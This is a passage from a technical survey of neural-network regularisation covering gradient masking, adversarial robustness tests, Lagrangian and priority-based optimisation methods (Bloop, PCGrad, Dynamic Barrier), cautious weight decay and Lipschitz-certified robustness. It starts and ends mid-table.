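| Lipschitz constant | 0 | 31.4 |

Comparing pairs of training inputs does not reveal the ripples either. Negrini, Citti and Capogna (2020), in *System Identification Through Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks*, estimate a network's Lipschitz constant from randomly selected pairs of training points. Their estimate would be zero here for any number of pairs.

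A penalty can detect the ripples only if it depends on the function away from the training inputs. Penalties that use moderate noise or random points between examples meet this condition. So does a small-weight penalty in a network with one hidden layer, because it acts on the function's total bending. With a single input, random points soon cover the whole range, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and random noise or lines between training images reach only a tiny part of that space.

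### Gradient masking

Unsampled points can also make robustness tests misleading. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network give a wrong answer. Attackers with access to the network usually find such changes by following the loss gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and stays within ε of the original. In the ripple example, FGSM finds a slope of zero at every whole number and changes nothing, although a shift of 0.05 would change the output from 0 to 1. This is an example of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients are small or uninformative, even though harmful changes exist nearby.

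Masking can also arise from rescaling the scores. Suppose a classifier's margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, is 2 and falls by 4 per unit of change in the input. A change of 0.5 removes the margin. Dividing all the scores by 100 reduces the slope to 0.04 and the margin to 0.02, so a change of 0.5 still removes the margin. Finlay and Oberman show that a small gradient guarantees robustness only if the margin is also large and the loss stays close to its straight-line approximation nearby.

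Hoffman and colleagues saw the effect of scale in a defence called distillation, which trains a network with its scores divided by 100. The FGSM and PGD attacks seemed to fail when they tested the network without this division. Restoring the division does not change the ranking of the classes, but it showed that the network was vulnerable.

Tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show the same problem in an ordinary image classifier. A ten-step PGD attack failed on 0.25% of images. The loss gradient's average size was 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. The stronger AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero, so the images with tiny gradients were vulnerable too.

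AutoAttack combines several attacks, including some that do not use the network's gradients, and needs no tuning. It became a standard test after stronger attacks defeated many defences that relied on masking, according to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Measured accuracy can vary considerably with the attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one classifier had 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Another, trained on images altered with FGSM, classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack. Surviving AutoAttack is strong evidence of robustness, but a proof would require a bound on the slope throughout the region around an input.

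### Robustness under strong attacks

The right penalty depends on which changes an attacker can make. If the attacker can change each input value by at most ε, the loss rises, to first order, by at most ε times the L1 norm of its gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the gradient (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the maximum rise is 0.7. If the attacker can instead make any change of Euclidean length 0.1, the maximum is 0.5. Finlay and colleagues use this first-order approximation to show that training on one-step attacks is equivalent to penalising the size of the loss gradient. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, is therefore the natural comparison for gradient penalties.

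Finlay and Oberman made this comparison in 2019 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, using a network with ReLU units. They penalised the squared L1 norm of the loss gradient. To guard against masking, they attacked each of 1,000 test images in four ways, including one that uses no gradients, and counted the most successful attack on each image. A limit such as 2/255 means 2 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest pixel values.

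| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, changes up to 2/255 | Accuracy, changes up to 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, up to 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

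The penalty made the network much more robust, but adversarial training with changes up to 2/255 gave higher accuracy than either penalised network in all three tests. Training with the penalty took half as long. Results were weaker on ImageNet, where the penalty was the squared Euclidean norm. With λ = 1 and changes up to 8/255, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for only 4% of images.

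Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a much better ImageNet result in 2024. They penalised the L1 norm of the loss gradient in a Swin transformer, starting from a pretrained model, and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Up to 1/255 | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
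| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At the largest change, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time, without using any altered images in training. In a separate test with PGD, accuracy fell towards zero as the allowed change increased. This is evidence against gradient masking, which can make a network appear robust even to very large changes.

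The gradient penalty's success depended mostly on the activation function. In a ResNet-50, an older image network, the penalty gave a robust accuracy of 6.8% with ReLU and 30.0% with the smooth GELU function, while adversarial training gave 31.6% and 32.6%, respectively. The formula for a single hidden unit helps explain why the penalty did worse with ReLU. ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty cannot move the bends, and the slope can jump just beyond an example. Finlay and Oberman may have had more success with ReLU partly because their finite difference measures the loss a short distance from each example.

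The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin transformer to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.0%, compared with zero after ordinary training. *DeepDefense* (2025) pushes the loss gradient to be parallel to the input, so that changes at right angles to the input have little effect.

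In 2025, Walker and colleagues connected the Jacobian's size to its direction through GrokAlign, the Jacobian penalty that they also used to speed up grokking. They proved that if a ReLU-type network minimises the main loss under a limit on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm at each training example, and has no constant term there, every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the input. The toy model's smallest exact fit, (1, 2), is likewise parallel to its training input. Walker and colleagues also proved that, among rank-one Jacobians, this alignment gives the greatest robustness to input changes of a given Euclidean length within the region where the network is linear.

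A convolutional network trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with the Jacobian penalty became more robust to AutoAttack with changes up to 4/255. With weight decay alone, robustness declined as training continued. This supports the earlier findings under a strong attack, but the training set was tiny and the experiment did not include adversarial training. It is much weaker evidence about large models than the ImageNet result.

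In their digit classifier, the penalty made each step only about 18% longer under the cross-entropy loss. It still reduced the time to 85% test accuracy by a factor of 6.41, slightly less than the reduction in steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which aims to stabilise explanations of a network's decisions rather than the decisions themselves, reports that Jacobian penalties require substantial extra computation. It recommends limiting how quickly the slope changes by replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function, which takes less computation.

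## Weighing the penalty against the main loss

Using any penalty requires deciding how much the main loss may rise in exchange for a lower penalty. The table shows three ways to combine the main loss L with an auxiliary loss A. In the toy model, A is half the squared size of the weights.

| Formulation | Problem | Setting | Toy-model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | minimise L + λA | λ = 5 | (0.5, 1) |
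| Hard constraint | minimise L subject to A ≤ ε | ε = 0.625 | (0.5, 1) |
| Strict priority | minimise A among the minimisers of L | none | (1, 2) |

The first two formulations can give the same weights here because both losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. For convex losses, under mild conditions, a solution of the constrained problem also minimises the weighted sum for some λ, but neural network losses are rarely convex.

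In *Position* (2025, since revised), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue against using fixed weighted sums for non-negotiable requirements. They say that there may be no λ that produces the constrained solution, that finding an acceptable λ can take many training runs, and that a weighted sum allows training to sacrifice the requirement for better performance.

### When no coefficient works

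Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, x ≈ 0.64 and cos x = 0.8.

The weighted sum is cos x + λ sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative between the endpoints, so the curve bulges upwards and its lowest point is always at one end of the range:

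| λ | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 0.64 | Value at x = π/2 | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | π/2, which breaks the limit |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | π/2, which breaks the limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 | both ends |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 0, which is stricter than necessary |

No value of λ leads to x = 0.64. At λ = 0.75 the slope there is zero, but the point is a maximum.

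The general explanation uses the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where lowering either loss raises the other. In the example, the points (cos x, sin x) form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses can reach only the parts of a front that bulge towards the origin, so here it can reach only the two ends.

This is a limitation of weighted sums, not of fixed coefficients in general. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) describes Chebyshev scalarisation, which avoids the problem by minimising the largest of the weighted losses. In the example, the larger of 3·cos x and 4·sin x is lowest at x = 0.64, where both equal 2.4. Another option is to penalise only the excess over the limit. The function cos x + μ·max(0, sin x − 0.6) has its minimum exactly at the limit, x = 0.64, for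 any μ above 2. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism.

Some evidence suggests that the problem arises in practice. In *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*, Gong, Liu and Liu trained text classifiers with a non-convex penalty that encourages sparse internal features. Weighted sums found only parts of the Pareto front, while a constrained method covered it evenly. However, they chose a penalty that makes the problem likely, and the experiment provides little evidence about penalties on weight size or smoothness.

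Gong and colleagues also note that a constraint does not depend on how one writes the auxiliary loss. Limiting the product of a network's spectral norms to 12 is the same as limiting the logarithm of that product to 2.48. In a weighted sum with the main loss, penalizing the product usually gives a different solution from penalizing its logarithm.

### Adjusting λ during training

The most direct way to train under a constraint is to let λ change. The Lagrangian combines the main loss with the amount by which the auxiliary loss exceeds its limit:

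L + λ(A − ε)

Here λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Each training step first updates the multiplier,

new λ = max(0, λ + η_λ(A − ε))

and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights with the new λ. The number η_λ sets how fast the multiplier changes. While A is above the limit, λ rises and training puts more weight on the penalty. When A is below the limit, λ falls. Setting η_λ to zero gives a fixed penalty again.

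Suppose the toy model starts at (1, 2) with λ = 0, η_λ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.625. The auxiliary loss is 2.5, so the first update raises λ to 0.1875. The solution that meets the limit is (0.5, 1) with λ = 5, and nobody had to know that coefficient in advance.

This simple version fails on the cosine example. Even with the correct multiplier, 0.75, gradient descent moves away from x = 0.64 because that point is a maximum of the Lagrangian. Ramirez and colleagues found that x either oscillated around the solution or stopped at one end of the range, depending on ε. Adding a multiple κ of the current violation to the accumulated multiplier fixes this. Control engineers call this method proportional–integral (PI) control.

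Near the solution, this has the same effect as adding (κ/2)(sin x − ε)² to the Lagrangian. For ε = 0.6, the curvature at x = 0.64 is then

−0.8 − 0.75 × 0.6 + κ × 0.8² = −1.25 + 0.64κ

This is positive for κ above about 1.95, so the maximum becomes a local minimum. Ramirez and colleagues used κ = 12 and recovered the correct x at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

Gong and colleagues are more sceptical of Lagrangian methods. They agree that the added squared term can help, but warn that it may not when the squared violation is non-convex. Ramirez and colleagues cite a theorem showing that enough damping allows convergence to any constrained minimum that meets certain regularity conditions. The theorem is local, so it does not guarantee that training will get near the best solution.

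*Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization* (2023) applies the same idea to weight decay. Each weight matrix has its own upper limit on a measure such as the squared norm, and its own multiplier, instead of one fixed decay coefficient. As in AdamW, the shrinkage is applied separately from the gradient of the main loss.

### The cost of finding a coefficient

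A limit has the same units as the quantity it restricts, while a coefficient only sets how much that quantity counts relative to the main loss. For example, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier that was allowed to use at most half of its weights. With a fixed penalty coefficient, they needed seven training runs to bring the share of active weights within one percentage point of the target. Coefficients of 0.001 and 1 gave shares of 84.5% and 25.3%, and 0.221 gave 50.5%. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in a single run.

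Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so the experiment shows how much work the search takes but does not show that missing the target hurts performance.

A second experiment does show such a loss. The task was to separate two classes of points with a linear model whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers as fixed coefficients and as values of η_λ:

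| Method | Settings that landed on 70% | Average probability | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | – | 54% | 99.5% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 2.15 | – | 75% | 74% |
| Fixed penalty, all values tried | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Lagrange multiplier | 15 of 20 | 70% | 84% |

The multiplier failed only at the five smallest values of η_λ, where it changed too slowly or not at all. In the successful runs it ended at about 1.83, between two of the fixed coefficients in the sweep. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. The experiment is still good evidence that η_λ is easier to set than a fixed coefficient, because a wide range of values led to the same solution. Updating the multiplier made training about 5% slower here and under 2% slower in the digit experiment.

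### Requirements and preferences

The third reason is accountability. Lowering a coefficient relaxes a requirement, as raising its limit does, but it can pass for routine tuning. A team could accept a few more unsafe responses from a language model in exchange for more helpful ones without ever saying so. This is more a point about practice than mathematics. A developer using a fixed penalty can still announce a target before training and check afterward whether the model meets it, but the method does not require a target.

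Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the better choice for a regulariser, a soft preference or a rough measure with no clear threshold. They advise readers to "use penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements". A squared-weight penalty used only to improve test results counts as a soft preference, because nobody knows in advance what size the weights should be.

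*IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, penalizes large output scores with a fixed coefficient of 0.0001 to keep the arithmetic stable. No particular score separates acceptable from unacceptable, so a limit on the scores would add little.

Constraints have practical drawbacks too. Training can oscillate, and estimating the violation from small batches of data makes the multiplier noisy. A model may also satisfy a limit on its slope at the training examples but exceed that limit on new data, a problem that a penalty does not solve either. Limits on weight size or on the product bound avoid this problem because they depend only on the weights and so hold for every input.

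### Projection and reparameterisation

A multiplier pushes a network towards its limit but does not keep it there at every step. Two other methods do, if the limit has a simple form.

Projection lets the optimiser take its usual step, then moves the weights to the nearest point that meets the limit. If a step in the toy model ends at (1, 2) and the limit on half the squared size is 0.625, projection moves the weights to (0.5, 1). For a matrix with a limit on its spectral norm, projection lowers every singular value above the limit to the limit. With a limit of 2, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 becomes the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.

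Reparameterisation computes the weights from other numbers, using a function whose output always meets the limit. For example, a layer can store a matrix V and use V/σ(V), where σ(V) is the spectral norm of V. The optimiser can change V freely, and the matrix the layer uses always has a spectral norm of 1. If V is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, the layer uses a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and about 0.33.

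Ramirez and colleagues recommend such methods wherever the limit is simple enough. A limit on the product of the spectral norms is harder to project onto than a limit for each layer, but in a ReLU network the choice matters little because rescaling can even out the layers' norms. For example, a limit of 2 on each of three layers allows the same functions as a limit of 8 on the product.

### Giving the main loss priority

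A constraint still requires someone to choose a limit. Strict priority avoids this choice by asking for the lowest auxiliary loss that costs nothing on the main loss:

minimise A(θ) among all θ that minimise L(θ)

Finding the minimiser of the main loss with the smallest penalty is a bilevel problem, because one minimisation is nested inside another. This approach makes sense when the main loss has many minimisers, as it often does for networks with more weights than training examples. Minimising the main loss plus λ times the penalty approaches the same solution as λ tends to zero, but a tiny λ also makes the penalty decrease very slowly during training.

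Hsieh and colleagues developed Bloop to avoid this slowdown. Let g be the gradient of the main loss and h the gradient of the auxiliary loss. Bloop looks for an update direction of the form

d = ωg + λh

and subtracts ηd from the weights. For small steps, the main loss falls by about η times the inner product ⟨d, g⟩. Plain gradient descent uses d = g, so its decrease is η‖g‖². To match that decrease, ω must satisfy

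ω‖g‖² + λ⟨h, g⟩ = ‖g‖²

Solving for ω and substituting it back gives

d = g + λ(h − (⟨h, g⟩/‖g‖²)·g)

The expression in the outer brackets is the part of the auxiliary gradient perpendicular to the main gradient. Adding it lowers the auxiliary loss without changing the main loss, to first order.

In the toy model at (3, 0), the prediction is 3 instead of 5, so g = (−2, −4), while h = (3, 0). Their inner product is −6 and ‖g‖² is 20, so the orthogonal part is

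(3, 0) + 0.3·(−2, −4) = (2.4, −1.2)

Subtracting a multiple of (2.4, −1.2) lowers the first weight and raises the second by half as much, so the prediction w1 + 2w2 stays the same. Gradient descent on the main loss alone would stop at (3.4, 0.8), but with suitable step sizes Bloop converges to (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest weights, for any λ above zero.

The formula does not work at an exact minimum of L, where g is zero and has no direction. Hsieh and colleagues therefore analysed points close to a minimum. Under certain smoothness assumptions, they proved that wherever Bloop's update is nearly zero, the weights nearly satisfy the first-order conditions of the bilevel problem. These conditions hold where the main loss is flat and no small move along its flat directions would reduce the auxiliary loss to first order.

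### An example with two parameters

A second example by Hsieh and colleagues shows how Bloop avoids the slow progress of a small λ. It has two parameters, a and b:

L = ½a²

A = ½((a − 1)² + b²)

The main loss is minimised only when a = 0 and does not depend on b. Among its minimisers, the auxiliary loss is lowest at b = 0, so the bilevel solution is (0, 0).

Setting the slopes of the weighted sum to zero gives a = λ/(1 + λ) and b = 0. The sum's curvature is 1 + λ along a and λ along b, so its condition number, the ratio of the two, is 1 + 1/λ. A high condition number slows gradient descent because the step size must be small enough for the direction of highest curvature, which makes progress slow along the direction of lowest curvature.

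For Bloop, g = (a, 0) and h = (a − 1, b). The orthogonal part of h is (0, b), so the update is d = (a, λb). This is the same as gradient descent on ½a² + (λ/2)b², whose minimum is at (0, 0) for every positive λ:

| λ | Solution of the weighted sum | Its condition number | Bloop's solution | Its condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0) | 101 | (0, 0) | 100 |
| 0.1 | (0.09, 0) | 11 | (0, 0) | 10 |
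| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 1 |

At the same λ, the two methods are about equally well conditioned. Bloop's advantage is that λ can be large without moving the solution. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weighted sum with λ = 0.01 takes about 138 steps to halve b, while Bloop with λ = 1 halves both parameters at every step.

The example is a favourable case because the main gradient always points along a. In a real network, the gradient's direction keeps changing, and each step has a finite length. Training also stops before it reaches the bilevel solution, so the choice of λ still affects the trade-off.

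### Noise and the moving average

Training on large datasets estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and this can make the projection useless. Suppose the batch gradient is the true main gradient plus random noise, and the noise is much larger. Its direction is then almost random. Removing a random direction from a vector with p entries takes away, on average, only 1/p of it, so the average update is

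g + λ(1 − 1/p)·h

This is the weighted sum with a slightly smaller coefficient. For an image network with 25 million weights, the coefficient changes by one part in 25 million.

Bloop therefore projects against a moving average of the batch gradients, m:

new m = (1 − ρ)m + ρ × (current batch gradient of L)

With ρ = 0.01, the average covers roughly the last hundred batches and reduces independent noise about fourteenfold. Bloop uses the average only for the projection. The main part of the update is still the current batch gradient, so optimisers such as Adam can process it as usual. Bloop adds two inner products per step and needs memory to store the average.

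The average has to change faster than the network does. In a test on a language model with λ = 0.2, ρ = 0.001 left the average out of date, and both losses were poor. With ρ = 0.9, the average was so noisy that training closely followed the weighted sum. The results for ρ = 0.01 and 0.1 fell between the two.

Hsieh and colleagues also proved that Bloop with noisy gradients converges towards points where the gradient of the main loss is zero, if the learning rate and ρ shrink suitably as training gets longer.

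### Tests of Bloop

Hsieh and colleagues tested Bloop on their handwritten-digit classifier, a network with two hidden layers and a penalty on the logarithm of the product bound. They also tested it on a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs, with half the squared size of the weights as the auxiliary loss. They repeated each experiment with a range of λ values to trace the Pareto front.

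In both cases, Bloop reached better combinations of the two training losses than the weighted sum did. The benefit on test data was clearer on ImageNet than on the digits.

The gains were larger when both losses measured prediction error. One experiment trained a language model on a large collection of web text and a small set of news articles. The other trained a translation model on 36 million general sentence pairs and 10,000 higher-quality pairs. Bloop achieved clearly better trade-offs between the two losses in both experiments, and the improvement also appeared on held-out text.

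Bloop had no advantage in one experiment, where a ResNet-50 with two output layers learned to classify both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images. All the methods had similar Pareto fronts. The network could improve on CIFAR-10 without getting worse on ImageNet, so there was little conflict between the two tasks for Bloop to resolve.

These results date from 2024, and the networks were small by current standards. They support Bloop when the losses conflict and the main loss does not fully determine the solution, but they do not show that the gains persist in large models.

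### PCGrad and Dynamic Barrier

Bloop is one of several methods that change gradients before combining them, a practice known as gradient surgery. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad for networks that learn several equally important tasks. If the gradients of two tasks have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then adds the results. Otherwise, it adds the gradients unchanged.

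Dynamic Barrier, by Gong and colleagues, gives one loss priority. At each step it considers only directions that lower the main loss at a required rate φ, and picks the one closest to the auxiliary gradient h. The solution is

d = h + max(0, (φ − ⟨g, h⟩)/‖g‖²)·g

To give the main loss strict priority, φ can be set to ‖g‖², the rate at which gradient descent lowers the main loss. Setting φ = L − c instead can keep the main loss L below a limit c. When L is below c, φ is negative, so the main loss may rise a little while the auxiliary loss falls.

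The table compares the update directions when the main gradient is (1, 0) and all coefficients are 1. With this gradient, the first entry of each direction is the rate at which the main loss falls, which is 1 for plain gradient descent.

| Method | Auxiliary gradient (−1, 1), in conflict | Auxiliary gradient (2, 1), in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) |
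| Dynamic Barrier | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Bloop | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

When the main and auxiliary gradients conflict, the weighted sum stops progress on the main loss, PCGrad halves it, and Dynamic Barrier and Bloop preserve it in full. When the gradients agree, Bloop discards the auxiliary gradient's potential help with the main loss, while the other three methods use it.

PCGrad does not solve the priority problem. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed losses or to a point where their gradients are exactly opposed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step and notes that the convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. PCGrad did work well for its original purpose, improving results by more than 30 percentage points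 on a set of simulated robot tasks.

Gong and colleagues tested strict priority with the squared size of the weights as the auxiliary loss. They fine-tuned two image networks on photographs of flowers and cars, and compared it with five fixed coefficients:

| Data and network | Worst fixed λ | Best fixed λ | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, AlphaNet-A0 | 96.6% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Flowers, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.4% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
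| Cars, AlphaNet-A0 | 90.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Cars, EfficientNet-B0 | 90.3% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Strict priority came within 0.1 percentage points of the best coefficient each time but never beat it. Its benefit was that it needed no coefficient search.

The theory behind Dynamic Barrier assumes exact gradients. When Hsieh and colleagues ran Dynamic Barrier and PCGrad with batch gradients, both behaved much like the weighted sum in every experiment, as their analysis of noise predicts. Their version of Dynamic Barrier left out the part that requires an estimate of the main loss and added a coefficient λ, so they did not test the complete method.

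More recently, researchers have looked for ways to avoid combining gradients at every step. Calanzone, Gazzé and Bacon, in *Fixed-Order Lexicographic Optimization via the λ-ladder Exponential Loss*, propose a single loss whose minimisers approach the strict-priority solution. Celik and colleagues instead train one network that takes the desired trade-off as an extra input, so a user can choose a point on the front after training.

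### Cautious weight decay

For weight decay, a simpler rule can give priority to the main loss. Ordinary decay shrinks every weight at every step, even when the optimiser is trying to enlarge it. The cautious version by Chen and colleagues first compares the signs of the weight w and the optimiser's update u, which training subtracts from the weight:

new w = w − η(u + λw) if u·w ≥ 0

new w = w − ηu if u·w < 0

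If u and w have the same sign, the optimiser is already moving the weight towards zero, and decay speeds this up. If the signs differ, the optimiser is moving the weight away from zero, and the rule switches decay off.

In the earlier example with a single weight, the main loss ½(w − 8)² and λ = 0.1, gradient descent with ordinary decay settled at 7.27. Cautious decay doesn't apply when the weight is between 0 and 8, because the gradient update is increasing it. Above 8, the update is decreasing the weight, so decay applies and speeds up the decrease. The weight therefore settles at 8, the minimum of the main loss.

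The argument for many weights is short. Under gradient descent with very small steps and ordinary decay, the main loss changes at the rate

−‖g‖² − λ⟨g, w⟩

The second term is positive when decay works against the main loss, and it can cancel the first. Training can then stop at a point where g is not zero. Cautious decay keeps only the products gᵢwᵢ that are positive, so the rate becomes

−‖g‖² − λ × (sum of the positive gᵢwᵢ)

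This is never positive and is zero only where g is zero, so decay does not move the stationary points of the main loss. Chen and colleagues proved similar results for momentum, Adam, Lion and Muon under idealised continuous-time training.

Once the main loss is flat, cautious decay can still move the weights among equally good solutions. It stops when no other nearby solution has every weight at least as close to zero. This is a weaker condition than having the smallest total size. In the toy model, cautious decay moves the exact fit (−1, 3) to (0, 2.5) because both weights can move toward zero. It leaves (5, 0) unchanged because shrinking the first weight would require enlarging the second. A vanishing weighted penalty or Bloop would reach (1, 2) from either start.

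### Results for cautious decay

Chen and colleagues trained language models with 338 million, 986 million and 2 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned AdamW, Lion and Muon with ordinary decay, then switched to cautious decay without changing any other settings. Cautious decay gave a lower validation loss for all three optimisers at all three sizes. Some of the gains were small, such as the drop from 3.014 to 3.006 for AdamW at 338 million parameters.

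The difference was larger in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. In the same setting, they tested whether the choice of weights mattered or only the amount of decay:

| Decay | Validation loss, AdamW | Validation loss, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| On a random set of weights of the same size | 2.82 | 2.73 |
| Where the weight and the raw gradient agree in sign | 2.75 | 2.74 |
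| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |

Cautious decay gave the lowest loss with both optimisers. Decaying a random set of weights should act much like ordinary decay with a smaller λ, because the set changes over time, yet it gave a higher loss than either ordinary decay with the full λ or no decay. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed, so the comparison is weak evidence about why cautious decay works.

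The same models also scored about two or three percentage points higher on most of six question-answering benchmarks. One of these gains was on the four-option MMLU test, where scores rose from 23% to 25%, which is no better than random guessing. On ImageNet, cautious decay raised accuracy by 0.16 to 0.61 points across three networks and three optimisers. *IMU-1* also uses cautious decay, with the signs of a Muon-like update determining which weights shrink.

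Cautious decay is less suitable when small weights are the goal. In the 986-million-parameter runs, it produced larger final weights than ordinary decay, though smaller than no decay. It also removes the upper limit that ordinary decay places on weights under Muon. With λ = 0.1, a single weight can reach a minimum at 20 under cautious decay, whereas ordinary decay would stop it at 10.

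## How a Lipschitz bound certifies robustness

A Lipschitz bound limits how much any change to an input can affect a network's output, so it can prove that no change up to a certain size alters the network's answer. Testing the network with attacks can't prove this, because even the strongest attack covers only some of the possible changes.

### Measured and proved robustness

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the study of adversarial examples to two groups that found them independently in 2013 and 2014. Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. Random noise of the same size rarely causes these errors, so ordinary testing does not reveal them. One of the groups bounded how much each layer could magnify a change, and suggested the very large bounds as an explanation.

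A network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified robust accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. Gradient masking can make accuracy under attack too high, and certified accuracy can be too low because a proof may fail for an input that is in fact safe.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network's answer may stay the same under every small change to its input, even if there is no practical way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the nearest point where the answer changes, but that distance may be tiny.

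Exact verification programs can determine whether any change up to a given size would alter a network's classification of a given input. But this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the programs are too slow for large networks. A Lipschitz certificate needs only the scores the network already computes and a single Lipschitz bound calculated in advance.

### The certified radius

Let M be the margin at some input, and let L be a Lipschitz bound on the vector of class scores. Suppose a change of Euclidean length r alters the top class's score by a and a rival's score by b. The Lipschitz bound gives

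√(a² + b²) ≤ L·r

The rival catches up only if b − a is at least M. Since (b − a)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)²,

b − a ≤ √2·√(a² + b²) ≤ √2·L·r

The answer therefore cannot change as long as

r < M/(√2·L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives it in a similar way. The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top score falls by L·r/√2 and a competing score rises by the same amount.

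With scores of 5 and 3, the margin is 2. If L = 10, the radius is 2/(10√2) = 0.1414, just above 36/255 (0.1412), the standard test radius for colour images. If L = 1, the radius is 1.41. A distance of 36/255 is small, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps out of 255, or every colour value in a 32 × 32 image by about 0.65 of a step.

Rescaling the scores shrinks L and the margin by the same factor, just as it does the slope at a single input, so the radius is still 0.1414. Robustness therefore can't be judged from L or the margin alone. Brau and colleagues tested a ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, whose margin on one photograph was 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the photograph reduced it to zero. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph, with a margin of only 0.34.

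Bounding the difference between two scores directly can give a larger radius. Suppose the last layer computes the scores 10h₁ + h₂ and 10h₁ − h₂, and the layers before it have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The last layer's spectral norm is 14.1, so a margin of 2 gives a radius of 0.1. But the shared term 10h₁ cancels when the scores are subtracted, leaving 2h₂. This difference changes at most twice as fast as the input, so the radius is at least 1.

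### Training for a larger radius

Tsuzuku and colleagues turned the formula into a training method. The user picks a target radius c. At each step, training estimates L by power iteration, adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class and then computes the usual loss. If the correct class scores 5 and the wrong class scores 3, with L = 10 and c = 0.1414, the wrong class's score rises to 5. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.88 to 0.50, so the example still has a large effect on training even though the network already classifies it correctly. Training can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering L.

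The target radius plays the same role as a penalty coefficient, but it is easier to interpret because it is a distance. If the radius is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless because it ignores its input.

On a small image classifier, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. An attack on the ordinary network succeeded at a median distance of 0.97, so on half the images the margin-trained network provably withstood changes larger than that. The bound also tightened, from about 40 times the steepest slope found in the ordinary network to 1.4 times the steepest found in the margin-trained one. This supports the argument by Kuang and colleagues that the product bound tightens once training acts on it.

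The team also attacked larger networks trained on photographs of house numbers. The Parseval network in the table has a penalty that pushes all the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Changes up to 0.2 | Up to 0.5 | Up to 1.0 |
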